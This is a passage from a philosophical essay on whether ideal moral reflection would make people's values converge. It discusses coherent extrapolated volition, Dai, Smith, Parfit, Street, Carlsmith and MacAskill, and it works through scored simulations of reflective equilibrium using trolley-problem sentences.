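Yudkowsky replies that Bob and Sally each believe their moralities are similar enough to give the same answer about abortion. If they're right about that, they are asking the same question, and at least one of them has answered it wrongly. If they're mistaken, they only think they disagree. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to make pencils would act differently without disagreeing about anything.

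Yudkowsky advises against taking this view of other people. He thinks even a psychopath shares our question if, fully informed, they would choose a pill that made them care about others. One commenter guessed that many people would take a pill that turned them *into* psychopaths if it didn't harm their social lives. Neither of them had evidence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* is less hopeful than Yudkowsky was in 2008, and describes it as unlikely that all humans embody the same moral questions.

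Chappell answered that Bob and Sally could truly disagree even if no argument would move one of them. He also asked which facts about Bob determine his morality. Suppose his morality is whatever he would believe after hearing all the facts and arguments. Then if Bob is too stubborn to give up a contradiction, his stubbornness counts as part of his values. To avoid this, one has to extrapolate a more reasonable Bob, and there may be several ways to make him more reasonable.

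If the fixed-computation theory is true, each person has something to be right or wrong about, but Jane and Eric have the same thing to be right or wrong about only if their starting points are similar enough. Whether they are is a fact about human beings that no definition of "right" can settle.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) had already faced this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, when he asked what a very powerful AI should do on behalf of everyone. He proposed that it should first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, and then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

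In his first example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but would ask for box B if he knew the diamond was there. In the second, Fred wants to kill Steve. He says it's because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, as he hopes it will, the wish to kill would horrify him. Giving Fred information is enough in the first case, but extrapolating what he wants in the second requires favoring one part of Fred over another, based on what he wishes he were like.

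Yudkowsky introduced three terms for what can go wrong. *Spread* means that the extrapolation has several likely results, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, you would turn down a banana if you got one but complain if you didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. You would readily agree with a wish at short distance, would need long education and argument to accept one at medium distance, and would not understand one at long distance.

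Yudkowsky called these terms ad hoc, and they don't correspond neatly to the two views of disagreement. A wish can be very distant and still be fully determined by what you value now. Spread comes closest to a failure of intrapersonal convergence, but he uses it both for random results and for results that are determined but too hard to compute. A lack of computation explains the second kind of spread. If the spread remained even after unlimited computation, the underdetermination view would be right about that wish.

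Further reflection can reduce spread or increase it. Someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they became a nicer person. But someone who can't decide what kind of person to become may face millions of later choices that all depend on that decision.

The proposal covers values that do not cohere. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made, the AI should leave the options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the attempt must fail "visibly and safely". Yudkowsky would let the AI try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement. If that failed too, the AI would give up, because humanity doesn't seem to want anything in the relevant sense. He also accepted that different reasonable definitions of what people want might each lead to a different stable result, as long as the result was a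 good place to live.

Yudkowsky did expect some agreement, because more knowledge would remove disputes about facts and more thought would remove poor solutions to problems. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side wishes the other harm, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This suggests people would agree about not hurting others, but it helps little with Jane and Eric, who both mean well. Yudkowsky thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of what to care about for people to discover, and said they would have to find the answer "by making the decision".

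Arbital's later account of the proposal distinguishes between local and general failures to agree. Extrapolated people might all want not to be turned into paperclips and still differ over pizza toppings, in which case the AI should protect them from paperclip machines and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If they agreed about nothing, the account would treat this as a reason to suspect the definition of extrapolation, rather than as evidence that people have nothing in common. This is sensible for questions such as whether starving people would want food, but less sensible as a test of convergence, because anyone who keeps changing the definition until people agree will eventually find agreement. Arbital also warns that a project that needed a dozen attempts would probably stop at the first one whose flaws its developers couldn't see.

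The forum post *CEV* argues that people's practical wishes resemble one another more than their ideals do, so agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates each person towards who they wish they were. It suggests combining everyone's present wishes first and then extrapolating the combination. If that gave a different result from extrapolating first and then combining, whoever designed the procedure would be deciding part of what humanity wants.

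### Dai's objection

In *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky compared moral judgment to multiplying a heap of two apples by a heap of three. The product is 6, even though you wouldn't find a 6 by grinding up the table. He argued that judging the world likewise means comparing it with a logical object that isn't located anywhere in the world.

Wei Dai (2012), in *Morality Isn’t Logical*, replied that moral reasoning doesn't resemble the reasoning we use to learn about logical objects. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is and can reliably check whether an argument is one. Once they have checked a proof in a consistent system, they needn't worry that somebody will prove the opposite. Moral philosophers have no such method, and they constantly make arguments that other arguments reverse or call into question.

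Suppose you would pay $10 to spare one hen from a cage but only $100 to spare a million hens. If you start from the $10, consistency seems to require that you pay up to $10 million to spare the million. But you can reverse the argument and start from the $100, and then consistency seems to require that you value sparing each hen at a hundredth of a cent. The arithmetic is right in both directions. It shows that your two judgments conflict, but not which of them to give up.

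Dai concluded that moral reasoning may lack even very basic virtues of a logical system, such as consistency. A person who considered the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, might reach entirely different conclusions. For all we know, somebody thinking about fairness is taking a "random walk" from one conclusion to the next as arguments turn up, in which case more thinking would take them further from where they began without bringing them closer to an answer.

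### Could ethics become more like mathematics?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought Dai had asked for too much. Pigliucci (2013) points out in *LessWrong on morality and logic* that logic includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects a proof. He adds that people also dispute evolution and the safety of vaccines, but that this is no reason to doubt either. The first point is fair, since few subjects would pass a test that requires proof. The second is less convincing, because biologists can examine fossils and genes, while in the hen example both arguments already use all the facts and differ in which judgment they rely on.

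Pigliucci also disagreed with Yudkowsky, arguing that logic needs axioms and cannot produce them. He thought human nature provides the axioms of morality. This would support the shortfall view if human nature gave everyone the same axioms, and enough of them to settle their disagreements, but Pigliucci doesn't show that it does.

RobbBB, a commenter on Dai's post, defended Yudkowsky by comparing moral philosophy to early mathematics. The Pythagoreans reasoned about numbers without defining them carefully and split into warring camps over whether irrational numbers existed, but later mathematicians still made the subject rigorous. RobbBB suggested that moral philosophers today could be in the Pythagoreans' position, and that concepts such as fairness could become as precise as biologists have made "dog". One could, for example, define fairness as a function that takes an unequal division among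 equally deserving people and returns an equal one.

Dai accepted that this might happen. He claimed only that we don't yet know how to reason carefully about morality, and that doing so may turn out to be impossible. He added that choosing a precise definition takes a different kind of reasoning from the kind we can do once we have one. This difference matters for RobbBB's own candidate definitions. "Morality" might mean the decision procedure that produces the best balance of good experience over bad, or the one that best satisfies preferences. Each is fairly precise, but they can give opposite verdicts, and we can't tell from the definitions which one we meant. Eric faced the same difficulty when he had to choose a fifth commitment.

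RobbBB asked for an example of a subject that had turned out to be impossible to reason about carefully. Dai offered the question "Which sets really exist?" and mentioned large cardinals, infinite collections so big that mathematicians cannot prove they exist from the standard axioms. The comparison is a good one because set theorists can reason rigorously about what follows from their axioms and still not know which axioms to adopt. Ethics could achieve the same rigour and still leave people to choose between precisely stated moral theories.

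Another commenter suggested that moral talk refers to a mathematical object that we can reach only through intuition. On this view, the order of arguments matters because framing and other biases distort our thinking on every subject, and mathematics is an exception only because proofs leave so little room for them. Dai asked what the object was, since it can't be whatever a person would say about morality after hearing every argument. A person who knew this was the definition could say anything and be right, like the calculator that predicts its own display.

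The commenter replied that what a person would say after hearing every argument could be a guide to the object without being its definition, just as a good calculator is a guide to sums. This answers the charge of circularity only if the object exists. The commenter conceded that an argument might permanently and unpredictably change someone's intuitions, so that they were no longer talking about the same thing. Dai thought this was fairly likely to be true of humans and said nobody had done the work to rule it out.

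### One algorithm, two answers

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that his moral arguments appeal to implicit reasons for action that he hopes are shared, and are not derived from axioms. He said these reasons still have some exact description, even if nobody can write it down. Dai asked whether this meant anything more than that our moral thinking is an algorithm, which would also be true of literary criticism.

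The claim that moral thinking runs as an algorithm is easy to confuse with the claim that this algorithm has a single stable output, regardless of the order of its inputs. The first claim means that a person's brain takes in arguments and produces judgments by some definite process. Anyone who thinks that brains obey physical laws can accept this, whatever they think about disagreement. The shortfall view depends on the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first.

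Eric can show why. He is about to hear arguments for the two rival principles about painless killing, and he can add either one to his four commitments, but not both:

- A: it is wrong to end a life that is going well for a trivial benefit.
- B: nothing we do to a hen is wrong unless it hurts her.

Suppose Eric considers the principles in the order he hears them. He accepts each one that is consistent with everything he has accepted so far and rejects the rest.

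| Order | First principle | Second principle | Painless killing | Cramped cages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | accepts A | rejects B | wrong | wrong |
| B, then A | accepts B | rejects A | permissible | wrong |

Nothing in this process is random. If *s* stands for Eric's four commitments and *f* for his rule, then

*f*(*s*, A then B) ≠ *f*(*s*, B then A).

Each result is also stable. However many times Eric goes back through the arguments, he has already accepted one principle, and the other still conflicts with it. Because *f* gives different results for different permissible orders, his extrapolated values don't depend on his starting commitments alone.

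A defender of the shortfall view can say that this is a bad rule, and that Eric should compare A and B side by side and keep whichever he finds more plausible. If he finds A 70% plausible and B 60% plausible regardless of order, he will always keep A. In that case his commitments included more than the list showed, and more thought has settled the question. But suppose that whichever principle he hears first gains 20 points because he has had time to get used to it. Then he will keep A if he hears A first, by 90 to 60, and B if he hears B first, by 80 to 70, and a change of mood could alter his choice in the same way.

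Logical inductors avoid this problem on questions that their axioms settle, because early errors don't affect their limiting prices. Nobody has shown that human moral reasoning has a similar property. Eric still concludes in either order that cramped cages are wrong, because this follows from commitments he never gives up. An AI that followed Yudkowsky's proposal would count Eric's opposition to the cages as part of what he wants, and would leave the question of painless killing open.

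Eric might discover that the order had swayed him and regard this as a bias, which would give him good reason to trust his conclusion less. But the Eric who heard B first would have the same reason to doubt his own conclusion, and neither could tell from the discovery which principle to drop.

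## What ideal reflection might leave open

Eric ended up with one of two stable moral views, depending on which argument he heard first. Perhaps this happened only because he reasons less well than he could. A better reasoner might see something that favours one of the two principles, and Jane might see it too. Philosophers have tried to test this possibility by imagining people who make no mistakes in reasoning and asking whether they would still disagree.

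### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith made an unusually bold claim for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He wanted to show how morality could give reasons to everybody, whatever they happen to want. His argument was roughly this:

1. People have reasons to act if, and only if, all fully rational agents would want the same things.
2. All fully rational agents would want the same things.
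3. So people have reasons to act, and these reasons are the same for everyone.

*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) describes Smith's fully rational agent as one who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Deliberating correctly includes imagining the options vividly and making one's desires coherent. Nothing in this definition requires the agent to end up with particular desires, so the second premise is a prediction about where good reasoning leads.

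The prediction covers every possible agent. If everyone alive wanted only pleasure, Smith would count their agreement as an accident, because there could have been people who agreed on something else. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* calls this condition "deceptively strong" and argues that Smith never dealt adequately with Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal. If even one contented criminal could think everything through and still want to rob people, the second premise would be false.

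Smith can accommodate differences in taste by treating a preference as part of a person's circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree with a wine drinker that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. As Sobel points out, this doesn't work for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would happily eat it if he came to like it. But he opposes cruelty and wants not to be cruel even if he would enjoy it. To converge fully, Smith's agents would have to agree on which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree on the ideals. Eric may think that caring about hens is an optional taste, like enjoying wine, while Jane thinks it is an ideal and that he ought to care about them even if he doesn't.

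Smith's main evidence for the second premise was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. He expected that as people's arguments improved, their beliefs about what is desirable would converge and their desires would follow. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he called this defence a failure. He now imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each study the other's premises and find satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian who wants as much well-being in the world as possible, and Shcanlon a contractualist who wants people to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

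Smith can't say, as we would like to, that one of them reasoned badly by starting from false moral premises, because his theory was supposed to identify the true moral claims by where ideal reasoners converge. In 1994 he tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now accepts that he couldn't define either fault without assuming which conclusions were right.

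Smith still believes that all reflective agents have the same moral obligations, but he now argues for this from what it is to be an agent. Just as a good parasite lives well off its host, a good agent is good at finding out what the world is like and satisfying its desires in it. In other versions of the argument, Smith has claimed that an ideal agent would want to help others exercise these abilities and not to interfere with them. The hard part is showing why an agent who has these abilities would care about other people's. Harman's criminal could be very good at learning about the world and getting what he wants, partly because he keeps his victims ignorant and poor.

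One can also reject the first premise. Sobel finds it absurd that he would have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose the ice cream he likes, just because some other rational agent wanted something different. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argues that our moral commitments don't depend on any expectation that rational agents must converge. If Sobel and Lenman are right, Jane can keep opposing cages without first showing that every rational being would agree. This makes divergence less troubling, but it doesn't make divergence less likely.

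### Same verdicts, different reasons

Derek Parfit argued for convergence between moral theories. In *On What Matters* (2011), he took three traditions that most philosophers regard as rivals and tried to show that their best versions agree. Baumann (2022), in *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge*, summarises the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. According to the best Kantian theory, we should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.
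2. These are the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, which is what the best consequentialist theory tells us to follow.
3. They are also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is what the best contractualist theory tells us to follow.
4. So the best versions of all three theories give the same verdicts.

The second premise is controversial. Suppose a ban on cramped cages would make things go best but would ruin Eric's uncle. Parfit would say that the uncle could still rationally will the ban, because a person can have sufficient reason to accept a heavy loss for a better overall outcome. Anyone who thinks the uncle is rationally required to protect his livelihood would disagree. Parfit also chose which versions of the theories counted as best, and revised them where he thought they needed improvement. He left out act consequentialism, the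 view that we should do whatever has the best outcome in each particular case, so the agreement doesn't include convinced act consequentialists.

Parfit's result may not resolve Jane and Eric's disagreement, even if all his premises are true. They could both accept that we should follow the principles that would make things go best and still disagree about how much a hen's suffering counts towards how well things go.

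Another group of philosophers, the consequentializers, claims that any plausible moral theory has a consequentialist twin. They construct the twin by treating whatever the original theory forbids as a sufficiently bad outcome. Foot's judge, for example, can save five hostages by framing an innocent man. If the original theory forbids this outright, its twin forbids it too, because the twin ranks an execution the judge arranges as a worse outcome, from his own standpoint, than five killings by rioters.

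Baumann argues that neither project removes the disagreement, because the theories still give incompatible explanations of why the verdicts are correct. Let V(T) be the verdicts that a theory T gives on all possible cases, and R(T) the reasons it gives for them. Then the two projects, if they succeed, produce pairs of theories for which

V(T₁) = V(T₂) but R(T₁) ≠ R(T₂).

Philosophers of science worry about a similar situation, in which two theories fit all the same observations but describe the unobserved world differently. Baumann adapts their sceptical argument to ethics:

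1. Even our best moral theory has rivals that give all the same verdicts.
2. At least one of these rivals is equally believable.
3. When two incompatible theories are equally believable, we should believe neither.
4. So we should not believe even our best moral theory.

Most of the dispute is about the second premise. In science, when two theories fit the data, one may be simpler, or a new observation may decide between them. But no new case can decide between two moral theories that already agree about every possible case. Consequentialists can say that it is never wrong to do what would have the best outcome. Their opponents say that even when consequentialists reach the right verdict, they give the wrong kind of reason for it. Baumann doubts that we would know how to weigh these considerations against each other.

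This is underdetermination of frameworks. The underdetermination view of moral disagreement is about verdicts. It says that for some questions, two people could each reflect as well as possible and end up with theories for which

V(T₁) ≠ V(T₂).

Only disagreement about which acts are right, rather than why they are right, matters directly for action. If Jane and Eric both refuse to buy eggs from caged hens, it makes no difference to the hens that Jane is a Kantian and Eric a consequentialist. A parliament can ban the cages without deciding whose explanation is right.

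People who agree on every case they have considered may still disagree on the next one. Foot and Thomson agreed that the driver of the tram may turn it, but their explanations lead to opposite verdicts on the bystander at the switch. Baumann's argument applies only to theories that match on all possible cases, and people have usually compared their views on only a few.

### A consistent Caligula

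The best-known argument against convergence uses characters whom Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), calls ideally coherent eccentrics. The most alarming is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula, borrowed from Gibbard, who wants above all to torture people for fun. He has his facts right, he reasons without error, and none of his values conflict. We can put the argument like this:

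1. Good reasoning starts from the values a person already has, and improves them by removing false beliefs and inconsistencies.
2. Someone could want above all to torture people without having any false beliefs or inconsistencies.
3. So good reasoning would not lead every possible agent to the same values.

Street holds that a person's reasons follow from their own value judgments together with the facts. On this theory, Caligula has conclusive reasons to torture people. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, raises five objections to the theory's supposed strengths. But a moral realist could accept the argument about Caligula without accepting Street's theory, by saying that Caligula reasons perfectly and is still wrong.

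Parfit describes another of the eccentrics, a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, which Parfit thought was plainly irrational. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, notes that if the man starts caring at midnight, when Tuesday begins, his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. We can criticise that conflict, but if he doesn't mind the agony even while he is feeling it, it is harder to say what mistake he has made.

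Good reasoning may favour simple values, as it favours simple theories in physics. That could count against the man, whose line between Tuesdays and other days seems arbitrary, but I don't think it counts against Caligula, because "cause as much suffering as possible" is as simple as "prevent as much suffering as possible".

Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, would reject the second premise. She argues that anyone who decides what to do based on reasons must value their own capacity to reason, and that consistency then requires them to value it in others. If she is right, Caligula contradicts himself whenever he tortures someone. He could reply that he values his own capacity because it is his, and Korsgaard has to show that this reply is inconsistent as well as selfish. Smith's new argument has the same difficulty with the criminal.

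Defenders of convergence could also say that nobody who loves torture is fully rational, however consistent they are. Sobel warned against this move. If people count as having deliberated properly only when they reach approved conclusions, then everyone who deliberates properly will agree by definition. But telling Caligula to think for longer would be useless, because he has finished thinking and lacks the right values to start from. This reply therefore saves convergence by giving up the claim that disagreement comes from too little reasoning.

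A better reply is that this Caligula is hypothetical. Smith's claim was about all possible agents, so one possible Caligula is enough to refute it. The shortfall view needs only actual people to converge, and their starting points may be much more alike. Street can accept this, since she thinks agreement among people comes from contingent similarities in their values and circumstances. The eccentrics show that consistency alone won't produce decent values, but not how far apart Jane and Eric would be after ideal reflection.

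### Which ideal self?

Caligula differs from other people because he starts from different values. A single person might also have several ideal selves who disagree, as Carlsmith points out in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He had been drawn to the theory that something is valuable relative to you if, and because, an idealised version of you would value it. (Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole.) He worries that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that perhaps nothing makes one of them correct.

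Some corrections to a person's values are easy to accept. Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness, and few people would think the information had corrupted him. Now suppose that a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. You are an altruist, and you know that it would convert you too. You would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. To work out your ideal values, we have to decide whether your ideal self has read the book.

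We could try to choose the procedure without consulting you, for instance one that gives you all the information there is. Carlsmith finds this the most attractive option, but the order in which you learn things might still affect what you end up valuing. Knowing all the facts also doesn't determine how much weight to give an intuition when it conflicts with an elegant principle. Requiring your ideal self to be calm or full of empathy would be a value judgment of our own.

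We could instead use the procedure for reflecting that you now favour. But you may be torn about procedures too, and your choice might depend on something as irrelevant as the weather. This option also implies that you can't be wrong about how to reflect. But if we learned that a procedure we endorsed would make us give up something we love, most of us would take that as a reason to doubt the procedure.

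The remaining option is to use the procedure your ideal self would choose, which is circular. Many procedures would produce an ideal self that approves of them. For example, someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could easily make you see the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Ideal reflection also has no obvious stopping point. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step, then asks why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices approach a limit. Nobody has proved anything similar about ideal selves, and we would have to specify which procedure we were extending before we could take a limit.

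A defender of convergence can hope that all reasonable procedures reach roughly the same conclusions. Carlsmith allows that they might, and adds that his ideal selves could agree about a great deal even if they don't. Hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. Similarly, Eric condemned cramped cages whichever argument he heard first, and only his view of painless killing depended on the order.

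Since nobody has access to an ideal self, people have to decide how far to trust the imperfect reflection they can do. Lukas Gloor, who has defended moral anti-realism in a series of essays, treats this as a choice between reflection strategies. A conservative strategy stays close to ways of thinking a person already trusts, such as reading and talking to friends. A more open-minded strategy might include radically new experiences or changes to the person's own mind. It could reveal more, but it could also leave the person with values they would now regard as a disaster. Gloor thinks deferring to future reflection makes most sense when your values are still unsettled and you trust the process that will settle them. So Eric, who can't decide about painless killing, has a good reason to wait. Jane, who has already built her life around protecting animals, may have much less to gain.

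One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested changing yourself in small steps, with each version approving the next. Carlsmith thought this was a sensible way to decide whom to defer to. It would probably prevent sudden, drastic changes in your values. But the commenter admitted that even the simplest steps involve value judgments, and two people who both take small steps can end up with very different values.

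Carlsmith doubts that even convergence would settle the matter. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What you would value under certain conditions is one more fact about you, and you still have to decide what to do about it.

### Free parameters

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom speculated that philosophers have made little progress on the eternal questions because the human brain is badly suited to philosophy. He compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If he is right, much better thinkers might settle questions that we have been unable to.

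In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect that superintelligent advisers and millions of years of simulated reflection would remove many factual mistakes and errors of logic. They don't expect everybody to agree as a result, partly because ethics has many free parameters, settings that a moral theory needs but its principles don't supply.

Two people who have both become classical utilitarians, and want to create as much pleasure as possible, have converged further than most of us ever will. But they still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which exact experience is best. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that nobody has ever had. If there are no moral facts to guide them, Moorhouse and MacAskill think that expecting them to choose the same experience is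 like expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomically large haystack.

Other theories have more free parameters. Someone who values both pleasure and knowledge has to decide how much pleasure a given amount of knowledge is worth, and how quickly the value of each additional unit declines. Reflection also has free parameters, such as how much weight to give simplicity and how far to let your views drift from where they started.

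Moorhouse and MacAskill think present agreement makes people too optimistic. Nearly everyone values health, but health is useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences can both support curing malaria. If they had far more power, the first might want to create beings in a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might find that future nearly worthless. Similarly, two people who walk in different directions from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

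Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them, whether or not moral realism is true. If it is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, because there is something for them to discover. But the truth might strike most people as strange or even alien. They might come to believe it and not act on it, or avoid learning it in case it moved them to act against their own interests. If moral realism is false, what is right for each person is closer to what they already want, but different people have much less reason to end up wanting the same thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining. For example, people with ordinary values could have the Milky Way, and a minority of utilitarians could have the other galaxies.

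They also doubt that all humans would converge with one another but not with aliens and AIs. This bears on the reply that Caligula is not human, which assumed that humans start from similar values. On their view, shared human preferences are far too vague to pick out one best future. If people did converge on one, something other than those preferences would have to lead them to it, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, and that would probably lead aliens to it too.

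I find this persuasive for the question they ask, which is whether people would agree on the best of all possible futures. Most moral disputes demand much less precision. Suppose that Jane and Eric both accept that a farming practice is wrong when

w × h > b,

where h is how much the hens suffer, b is how much people benefit, and w is the weight of a hen's suffering relative to a human's. No principle fixes w, so it is a free parameter. Jane sets it at 0.9 and Eric at 0.1. If cramped cages cause suffering equal to 100 times the benefit, both of them condemn the cages, as would anyone with a weight above 0.01. If a roomier barn causes suffering equal to only twice the benefit, Jane condemns it and Eric doesn't.

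Reflection might therefore settle many questions that depend on w without ever settling its value. To find out which questions, we would need to know how widely people's weights vary after reflection, and we can't learn that from philosophical argument.

### When neither option is better

Some questions may have an answer that nobody in the dispute is giving. Isaiah Berlin argued in 1958 that there are many ultimate values, that they conflict, and that no common measure ranks them all. If so, a society that gives up some equality for more liberty might be neither better nor worse than one that does the opposite. Perfect reasoners could then all agree that the question of which society is better has a determinate answer, namely that neither is.

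Ruth Chang and others have used an argument from small improvements to show that "neither is better" need not mean "they are equally good". Suppose Jane can give her savings to a hen sanctuary (A) or to a scholarship fund (B), and after long thought she judges that neither gift is better. Now imagine a slightly improved gift to the sanctuary (A⁺), which pays for one extra hen. If A and B were exactly equal, anything better than A would also be better than B:

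if A = B and A⁺ > A, then A⁺ > B.

But Jane doesn't think one hen decides which gift is better. If she is right, A and B were not equal. Many philosophers conclude the two gifts are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

A defender of the shortfall view can reply that Jane may not have worked out which gift is better. Suppose you can't tell which of two large jars holds more coins. If someone adds one coin to the first jar, you still can't tell, yet one jar may well hold more, and you could find out by counting. Jane's reaction to the small improvement shows that she doesn't regard the gifts as precisely equal, but it can't show whether she has finished reasoning.

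Parity and incomparability also differ from underdetermination. If the question is underdetermined, Jane could conclude that the sanctuary is better and Eric that the scholarships are, without either making a mistake. If the gifts are on a par, both conclusions are false, and enough good reasoning might lead Jane and Eric to give them up. In that respect, the shortfall view would be right about their disagreement.

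Jane and Eric would still have to decide what to do with their savings. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one and thereby gain a reason to choose it. Jane could commit to the hens and Eric to the students, while each agreed that the other's choice was just as reasonable. This works for their own savings, but a country can have only one inheritance tax. If two rates were on a par, its citizens would have to choose between them by voting or some other procedure.

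## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophical argument can show that careful reflection might leave a question open, but not how often that would happen. Several philosophers have written programs in which an artificial reasoner follows the method of reflective equilibrium. They can run these programs from thousands of different sets of commitments, compare where the runs end, and at least count how often the simulated outcomes differ.

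Much of this work responds to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who asked in 2010 whether people who used the method of reflective equilibrium without mistakes would end up with the same views. They granted for the sake of argument that each person would reach a single equilibrium, but denied that people with different starting points would all reach the same one. They wrote that one might well think a good method of inquiry should bring people who follow it impeccably to agree over time. If reflective equilibrium doesn't do that, it may be too weak to justify anyone's views. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, adds that even the point they granted needs checking, because if one person can reach two equilibria from the same starting point, two people who agree about everything at the outset can reach different ones.

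### A score for moral views

Critics and defenders had argued about convergence since the 1970s without a precise account of what it means for principles and judgments to fit together. Beisbart, Betz and Brun gave one in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their model has a fixed list of sentences about some topic, each with its negation, and a fixed list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept, and their theory is a smaller set of sentences, the principles, meant to imply those commitments.

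The person starts with some initial commitments, which may conflict with one another in ways they haven't noticed. They choose the theory that scores best given those commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory, then a new theory, and so on until neither changes. If two options score equally well and the person holds neither already, the program picks one at random. The score is

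Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F.

A stands for account, which measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. S stands for systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply a lot. F stands for faithfulness, which measures how much of the initial commitments survives. The three weights, αA, αS and αF, add up to 1 and fix how much each goal counts when they conflict. The measures themselves are

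- A = 1 − (a/N)²
- S = 1 − ((p − 1)/m)²
- F = 1 − (f/N)²

where N is the number of sentences, not counting negations separately. To find a, add 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each thing the theory implies on which the person has no view. The theory has p principles and implies m sentences, including the principles themselves, and f is the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or reversed. Because of the squares, a single misfit costs little and several together cost a lot. A theory with only one principle gets full marks for systematicity, however little it implies.

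A person is in full equilibrium if their commitments are exactly what their theory implies and no other combination of commitments and theory would score higher. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the process always stops and that the score never falls along the way. The process can stop below the highest possible score, because the person changes only the theory or only the commitments at each step.

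One of their examples shows how a single person could reach two equilibria. The person has five commitments, a to e. Principle P implies a, b and c but contradicts d, while principle Q implies c, d and e but contradicts b. Nobody can accept both principles, and the example is symmetrical, so neither scores higher and the program picks one at random. The person keeps c either way, but accepts b and rejects d under P, and does the reverse under Q. More computation wouldn't help, because the two equilibria are equally good by the person's own standards.

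### Four sentences about trolleys

Exact ties are rare in real life, and a better test is a case where the considerations on each side are different. Freivogel takes four sentences from a reconstruction of Thomson's later work on the trolley problem:

- s1: The judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- s2: The bystander at the switch may turn the trolley onto the one workman.
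- s3: The bystander on the bridge must not shove the heavy man.
- s4: A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

The initial commitments are s1, s2 and s3, the verdicts Thomson defended in 1985. The principle s4 implies s1 and s3, but also implies that s2 is false.

Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. The person first chooses a theory. A theory consisting of s4 alone contradicts one commitment and implies one sentence on which the person has no view (s4 itself), so a is 1.3 and account is 1 − (1.3/4)², or about 0.894. Systematicity and faithfulness are both 1, and the total is about 0.942. The person could instead use the three verdicts as principles. That theory fits the commitments almost perfectly, but its three principles imply only four sentences, so systematicity is 0.75 and the total is about 0.909. The person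 therefore chooses s4.

The second step is to revise the commitments. If the person accepts everything s4 implies, account rises to 1. Faithfulness falls to 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375, because they have reversed one initial commitment, and the total is about 0.994. If they accept s4 but keep s2, the total is about 0.966. So they give up s2 and conclude that the bystander must leave the switch alone, which is roughly what Thomson eventually concluded. Nothing changes in the next round, and the person is in full equilibrium.

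Would different weights have saved s2? The formulas give a simple answer. The equilibrium with s4 as the theory scores 1 − αF/16, since its only cost is one reversed commitment. The rival, which keeps the three verdicts as principles and rejects s4, scores 1 − αS/4, since its only cost is a clumsy theory. The rival is therefore better whenever faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. (A third option is to accept s4 and s2 together and live with the contradiction. It scores 1 − αA/16, but it isn't an equilibrium.)

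Freivogel ran his larger simulations, described below, with five settings of the weights. Applying the same formulas to the trolley example under each setting gives these results:

| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Score with s4 as theory | Score with the three verdicts as theory | The process ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.863 | s2 given up |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.994 | 0.913 | s2 given up |
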